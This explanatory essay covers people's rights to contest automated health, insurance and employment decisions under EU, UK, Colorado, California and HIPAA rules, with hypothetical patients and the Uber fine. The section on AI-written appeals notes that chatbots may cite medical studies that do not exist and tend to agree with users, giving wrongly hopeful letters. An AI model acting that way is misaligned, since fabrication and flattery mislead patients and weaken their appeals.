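A reviewer's rate of agreement with the software, like the reversal rate, is inconclusive. A clinician who upholds 98% of the software's denials may be careless, or the software may be good. Medicare could find out by adding cases with known errors to the vendors' queues and counting how many the clinicians catch. It could also have clinicians record their own decision before they see the recommendation, just as an app can ask how someone feels before showing a label. This would take more of their time and reduce the savings from automation.

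### Appeals written by AI

Patients have begun to use AI as well. Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare bile duct cancer, needed a liver transplant that her insurer refused to cover. Potter recounts that she won after repeated denials, with help from a company that uses AI to draft appeals. She received the transplant in May 2026. It is unclear how much the AI contributed, since her doctors at a leading cancer hospital also supported the transplant.

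A chatbot can explain a refusal letter, find the insurer's criteria and draft a decent appeal in minutes. Appealing then takes less knowledge and time, which could help people who can't afford a lawyer. But a chatbot can't supply a missing scan or persuade a busy doctor to write a letter. It may also cite a medical study that doesn't exist, which would give the insurer a reason to dismiss the appeal. And since chatbots tend to agree with their users, a patient who was rightly denied coverage may get a persuasive letter and false hope.

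If appeals become easy, insurers will receive more of them. Suppose that patients appeal 500 of 1,000 denials instead of 100, and win 250 instead of 80. About three times as many patients have a denial reversed, but the success rate falls from 80% to 50%, and an insurer might say that AI has produced a flood of weak appeals. The risk is that the insurer handles the extra appeals with less human review. If its reviewers used to spend an hour on each appeal and it hires nobody else, they now have 12 minutes. It could also use software to answer letters that patients wrote with AI, and have a person sign the result.

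Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI* describes this contest as already under way. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, told PBS that insurers could use AI to identify patients who won't appeal, or who won't live long enough to finish an appeal. She described this as a risk, not a known practice. If insurers did this, it would undermine the appeals process, because the patients least able to contest a denial would be the most likely to get one.

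A rule that capped appeals or banned AI-written letters would mostly hurt patients who have no other help. It would be fairer to judge an appeal by its medical evidence, whoever or whatever wrote it, and to make insurers pay for enough reviewers. Oliva would prefer fewer illegal denials in the first place. The software that writes appeal letters could help with that by telling a doctor's office which record is missing before the insurer decides.

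## The right to contest in law

John's insurer refused to pay for physical therapy after his second shoulder operation. He could appeal because American insurance law allows it, whether or not software was involved. Laws about automated judgements are newer and mostly narrower. They divide contestability into four rights: to see the data and reasons behind a result, to correct a record, to contest a decision, and to have a person review it.

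A person can have one of these powers without the others. An app flagged Ruth for depression after her watch spent several nights on the bedside table and recorded them as sleepless. She could find the false entries if she could see her record, and remove them if she could correct it. The company might allow both and still leave the flag in place, unless the law also required it to consider and answer her objection. Human review is separate too, because a reviewer may go through her file without asking what she thinks.

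### Seeing the data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, including medical records, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. In *FT v DW* (2023), a German patient who suspected a dentist of mistakes wanted a copy of their file. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the first copy had to be free and that the patient didn't have to give a reason, so people can use Article 15 to prepare a complaint.

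Getting the reasons for a result is harder. Article 15 provides for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but guarantees it only for the serious automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. The Court explained the phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone operator had relied on an automated credit check to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the ruling requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

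The judges said that sending the customer a formula would not be enough, but that telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be. This is a counterfactual explanation, so a company could comply with the ruling without giving people the evidence they need to overturn a result.

### Whether a score can be inaccurate

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. Ruth has a clear case for correcting the sleepless nights recorded in her data, because they never happened. It is less clear whether she could use Article 16 to contest the flag itself.

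The leading case concerns Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, although the comments were opinions. But he could not use the right to correction to improve his answers. The data would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the comments didn't record what the examiner thought.

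By analogy, Ruth's flag would be inaccurate if it belonged to another patient, or if her file recorded 0.82 when the software had produced 0.62. *Nowak* is less useful to her if the file correctly records a bad inference. European regulators' guidelines on profiling, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, go a little further and say that the right to correction covers scores as well as the data behind them. The regulators' own example shows the limits of that right. A doctor's computer puts a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease, and he never gets it. The regulators say the profile wasn't necessarily inaccurate, since it only put him at higher risk than others. He may still add a statement, perhaps based on a better system that used more information.

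Whether a person can have an output corrected may therefore depend more on its wording than on its quality. "Ruth is depressed" is false if she isn't, but "Estimated probability of depression: 0.62" is true as long as the software made that estimate, even if it did so badly. A company that wanted to avoid corrections could express all its conclusions as probabilities, although users might still read them as plain statements.

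A later case is more encouraging for people whose best evidence is their own account. In *Deldits* (2025), a refugee asked Hungary's asylum authority to change the sex in his record from female to male. The Court ruled that the authority had to correct an inaccurate entry about gender identity, and that it could ask for reasonable evidence but not for proof of surgery. The Court didn't mention moods or stress, but its ruling shows that Article 16 can limit the proof an institution demands about something the person knows best.

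Under Article 18, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. Under Article 19, the organisation must tell everyone who received the data that it has been corrected, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Nadia's watch company corrected her stress score for the wedding, it would normally have to tell the health coach.

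### Contesting a decision under Article 22

Article 22 contains the EU's right to contest. As Rijo explains, it applies only when software alone has made a decision that changes someone's legal position or affects them "similarly significantly". Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

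In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, Bayamlioğlu treats this right as a guarantee of due process that also has consequences for transparency, since people can't contest decisions they can't see. But the article doesn't say who should hear an objection, how soon, or what would make it successful.

#### When a score counts as a decision

In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving a poor credit score for her from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. The bureau argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in people's protection, because the lender made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and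 the bureau, which did know, would not have counted as making a decision.

Health scores can create the same gap, because software companies calculate many of them and hospitals or insurers act on them. However, the ruling concerned contracts, and the German court had found that banks nearly always refused a loan when the score was low. A doctor who reads a depression flag and then interviews the patient does not follow the flag that closely. An insurer might follow a prediction that closely if it expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, as STAT reported of naviHealth in the United States.

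#### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected signs of possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

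The fine shows little about how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found none. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the complaints, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The case also bears on the timing of human review, which matters because a driver who gets his account back after a week has still lost a week's income. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes Uber's reply that its policies include human reviews. But the authority's deputy chair said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

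Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes an earlier case, decided in 2023, in which Uber said that people had been involved in its decisions to dismiss drivers. The court found that their reviews were "only a symbolic act". The Dutch authority's draft guidance similarly requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority also found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

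### What may change in Europe

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under a contract, an organisation could let software alone make a decision even if a person could have made it. According to PPC Land, the Uber case would have looked different under that text. That is probably true of the prohibition, which the proposal would weaken, but people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

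Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to have an organisation explain the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision about a person, and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes Article 86 as an extension of the right to contest, and praises it for covering decisions in which people took part, which Article 22 does not. Calling it an extension of the right to contest is too generous, because Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to hear an objection or change a result.

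Article 86 also leaves out much of medicine. It covers systems listed in the act's third annex, which includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, and software for emergency triage. The list also includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but doesn't mention the handling of claims. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on this list, so it falls outside Article 86.

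Under the act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 package would keep that date but postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, to December 2027 at the latest for the systems on this list. The right would then apply before the rules that define which systems it covers, and an organisation could well argue that it owes no explanation until those rules apply.

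### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most kinds of significant decision by software alone, provided they tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and Article 22D lets ministers specify what that means.

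The new law restricts automated decisions less in lending and hiring than in health. Under Article 22B, software alone can't make a significant decision using health data unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision meets a substantial public interest test and is either authorised by law or needed for a contract. Most refusals of care use health data, so the older, stricter approach still applies to them. The rights to see and correct data remain similar to those in the EU.

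### Colorado's law and its unfinished rules

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect with Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The new law applies when software materially influences a decision about, for example, jobs, housing, insurance or healthcare, even if a person makes the final decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from 1 January 2027 an organisation that makes such a decision against someone must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to see and correct their personal data, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 organisations usually get 60 days to fix a violation.

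As first introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines meaningful human review in more detail than the GDPR does. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the available primary evidence, must have the authority to change the decision and must not "default to the system output". That would rule out sign-offs like those that reportedly took Cigna's doctors 1.2 seconds. But this version offers review only as far as is "commercially reasonable", and it does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

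Lawmakers amended the bill but kept the exception for scores, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirms. Colorado thus settles the question that *Nowak* left partly open, against people like Ruth. She could correct her sleep record but not her score of 0.62. To challenge the score, she could only ask a human reviewer to stop relying on it.

The exemptions are a larger problem for health. The introduced text exempted medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration, many insurers, and most organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, a group that includes hospitals and health plans. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the signed law makes special accommodations for all of these. So although the law names healthcare as one of its subjects, it may apply to few of the organisations that provide or pay for it.

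The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and published an interim draft on 6 October 2026, before a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses needed at least a year to comply after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A court could also delay the law, since the AI company xAI is challenging it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

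Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked for changes in the other direction in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill imagines a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". The applicant can't do much with that, but could investigate a statement that the record showed four months of experience when the job required twelve. Ruth would also benefit from reading "seven nights without sleep" instead of "health information". Thornhill also wants protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, which matters most to patients who need care in the meantime.

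### Two California laws about work

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that take opposite approaches to automated judgements about workers. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that SB 947 will stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone from 1 July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on software, a human reviewer must first corroborate the output with other information, such as work samples or witness interviews. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker then gets a notice and can ask for a description of the data.

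SmarterArticles warns that the reviewer may check the machine "using the machine's own numbers", but the requirement to consider other information makes this less likely. The worker learns about the software only after the decision, and she can't sue because only public officials can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation.

The other law, AB 1883, bans workplace AI surveillance tools from inferring employees' emotional states or collecting data from their nervous systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exempts tools that ensure safety. A right to contest these inferences would be a poor remedy. To dispute the label "angry", a worker would have to tell her employer how she really felt, which she may want to keep private. She might also accept the label even if it was wrong, as many people did in the experiments with false emotional feedback.

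The EU has had a similar ban since February 2025. It prohibits inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The scope of both bans depends on what counts as an emotion. The European ban probably doesn't cover a tool that reports that someone is "tired", while "stressed" is a borderline case.

California's general privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that large businesses must usually let people opt out of significant automated decisions or appeal to a human with the authority to overturn them. The rules name healthcare services, but the underlying privacy law excludes most medical information that HIPAA or the state's medical confidentiality law already protects.

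### Disagreeing with a medical record in the United States

HIPAA's privacy rule lets patients ask a healthcare provider or health plan to amend their records. The organisation has 60 days to act and can take another 30 if it explains the delay. It may refuse if the record is "accurate and complete", if the patient has no right to see that part of the file, or if someone else created the information and is still available.

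If the organisation refuses to amend a record, the patient can write a statement of disagreement. The organisation may write a rebuttal, but it must attach or link the patient's statement to the disputed record. Whenever it passes that record on, it must include the statement or an accurate summary of it. If the organisation accepts the amendment, it must make reasonable efforts to tell the people the patient names, and anyone else it knows may have relied on the old version to the patient's detriment.

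Unlike many newer designs, this old procedure keeps the objection attached to the label, so the next doctor to see a depression flag would also see that Ruth disputes it. But nobody has to decide who is right. A hospital could also argue that the flag is accurate because it records what the software produced, much as an examiner's comment records what the examiner thought. If another company had calculated the score, as with Kathryn's opioid risk, the hospital might refuse on the ground that it hadn't created the information.

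### Rules, standards and reasons to win

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have both an individual right to contest AI decisions and system-wide regulation. They classify processes for contesting in two ways. First, a "contestation rule" sets details such as deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, while a "contestation standard" establishes only that people may contest and leaves the details to others. Second, a process can be purely procedural or substantive. A substantive process specifies grounds on which a person is entitled to win.

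US federal law on credit card disputes is a good example of a substantive rule, and it is more complete than most of the powers described above. It lists what counts as a billing error and gives the cardholder 60 days to complain. The bank must resolve the matter within two billing cycles and can't demand the disputed amount in the meantime.

| Power | Are the details fixed? | Does it give grounds for winning? |
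|---|---|---|
| EU, correcting data (Article 16) | Partly: a deadline and a duty to tell recipients | Yes: the data are inaccurate or incomplete |
| EU, contesting a decision (Article 22) | No | No |
| UK, contesting a decision (Article 22C) | No, though ministers can add some | No |
| Colorado, correction and review | Partly, with rules still to come | Yes for factual errors, no for scores |
| California, corroboration at work (SB 947) | Partly: a check before the decision and a notice after it | Yes, but the employer's reviewer applies them |
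| HIPAA, amending a record | Yes | Partly: the organisation must have a permitted reason to refuse |

General legal standards can adapt to new technology, and a hospital and a bank probably need different procedures. But if the law leaves the details open, the organisation that made the decision usually fills them in. Article 22, for example, gives people a right to contest a decision but doesn't define the grounds on which they would win, so an organisation can hear every objection without changing anything. Someone who is ill is likely to do better with a fixed deadline and a named reviewer than with a general right whose meaning she has to establish in court.

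### Three results under these laws

Suppose Nadia gets a stress score from a consumer app, Ruth finds a depression flag in her medical record, and John's insurer refuses to pay for his therapy. The table shows roughly what each could do.

| | Nadia's stress score | Ruth's depression flag | John's refusal of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | See it, correct the data and add a statement | The same, and contest it if the flag in effect decides something important | Contest it if software decided alone; sometimes get an explanation under Article 86 |
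| UK | See it, correct the data and add a statement | As in the EU | Contest it and get human intervention if software decided alone |
| Colorado's AI law | Nothing | Probably nothing, because of the exemptions | Probably nothing, because of the exemptions |
| California's privacy law | See it and request a correction, if the company is large enough | Usually nothing, because health privacy law applies instead | Usually nothing, for the same reason |
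| HIPAA | Nothing, unless the app works for a provider or health plan | Request an amendment and attach a disagreement | The same for his records, but not for the refusal |
| US insurance law | Nothing | Nothing | Appeal, and in some cases get an outside review |

#### The refusal of care

Insurance law gives John the strongest position. If his coverage comes through an employer, federal rules give him at least 180 days to appeal and free copies of the relevant documents. The reviewer can't be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. Since 2025, California has also required a doctor or other qualified health professional to make any refusal on grounds of medical necessity. Strikingly few patients use these rules, even though they are detailed and provide substantive grounds.

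In the EU, John could use Article 22 if software had refused him by itself. An insurer could avoid Article 22 by having a doctor really consider the case and decide it. John would then depend mostly on his insurance contract or national health law.

#### The flag in a medical record

Ruth can see her flag and dispute it in writing almost everywhere, but nobody has to remove it unless she can show that it is inaccurate in the narrow legal sense. Article 22 would help her only if the flag had an important effect without a clinician's real involvement, such as taking her off a surgery waiting list. If a doctor saw the flag and then took her less seriously, she might suffer just as much, but she would have no automated decision to contest.

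That gap is hard to close by widening the definition of a decision. A doctor's impression of a patient doesn't form on a specific date, and a court could hardly review it. Ruth would probably benefit more from the right to attach her own account, or the clinical interview that found no depression, than from a right to contest.

#### The stress score

No law in the table gives Nadia a right to have someone reconsider a stress score that has no further consequences. In the EU and UK she can see the score, correct the data and perhaps add a note saying she was at a wedding. If the app processes her health data with her consent, she can also withdraw that consent and usually have the score deleted, which is easier than getting the score itself corrected.

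California comes closer than most of the United States to giving people a right to contest these judgements. In 2022 its attorney general concluded that people can ask a business for the inferences it has drawn about them. If a business refuses to correct health information, the person can add a statement of up to 250 words about each disputed item. However, the state's privacy law doesn't apply to small companies, and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't apply to a watch company that deals directly with consumers.

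This gap is partly reasonable. Formal appeals over a private label would not be worth holding, and the moral arguments for a hearing are weak when the user can take the watch off. But the test of significant effects applies to one decision at a time. Three years of scores like Nadia's 82 could change how she sees herself, or how her company's health coach treats her, even if no single score harmed her or was significant enough to contest.

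If her employer used the scores to decide whether she could return to work, several of these laws would begin to apply. By then she might have hundreds of old labels to dispute and little memory of the days they described. Extending HIPAA's rule to wellness apps would be a modest remedy. A company that shares a score would then also have to share what the user wrote about it at the time.
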